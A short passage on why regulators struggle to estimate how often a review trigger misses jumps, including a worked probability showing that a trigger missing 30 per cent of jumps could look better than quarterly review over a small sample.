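Regulators can measure how long their own reviews take, but it is much harder to learn what share of jumps a trigger misses. They could count the jumps that annual reviews find and triggers had missed, but this leaves out any jump that both miss, and collecting enough cases would take years. A trigger that misses 30 per cent of jumps still has a 15 per cent chance of missing at most one of the first ten, which could lead a regulator to conclude wrongly that it beats quarterly review.
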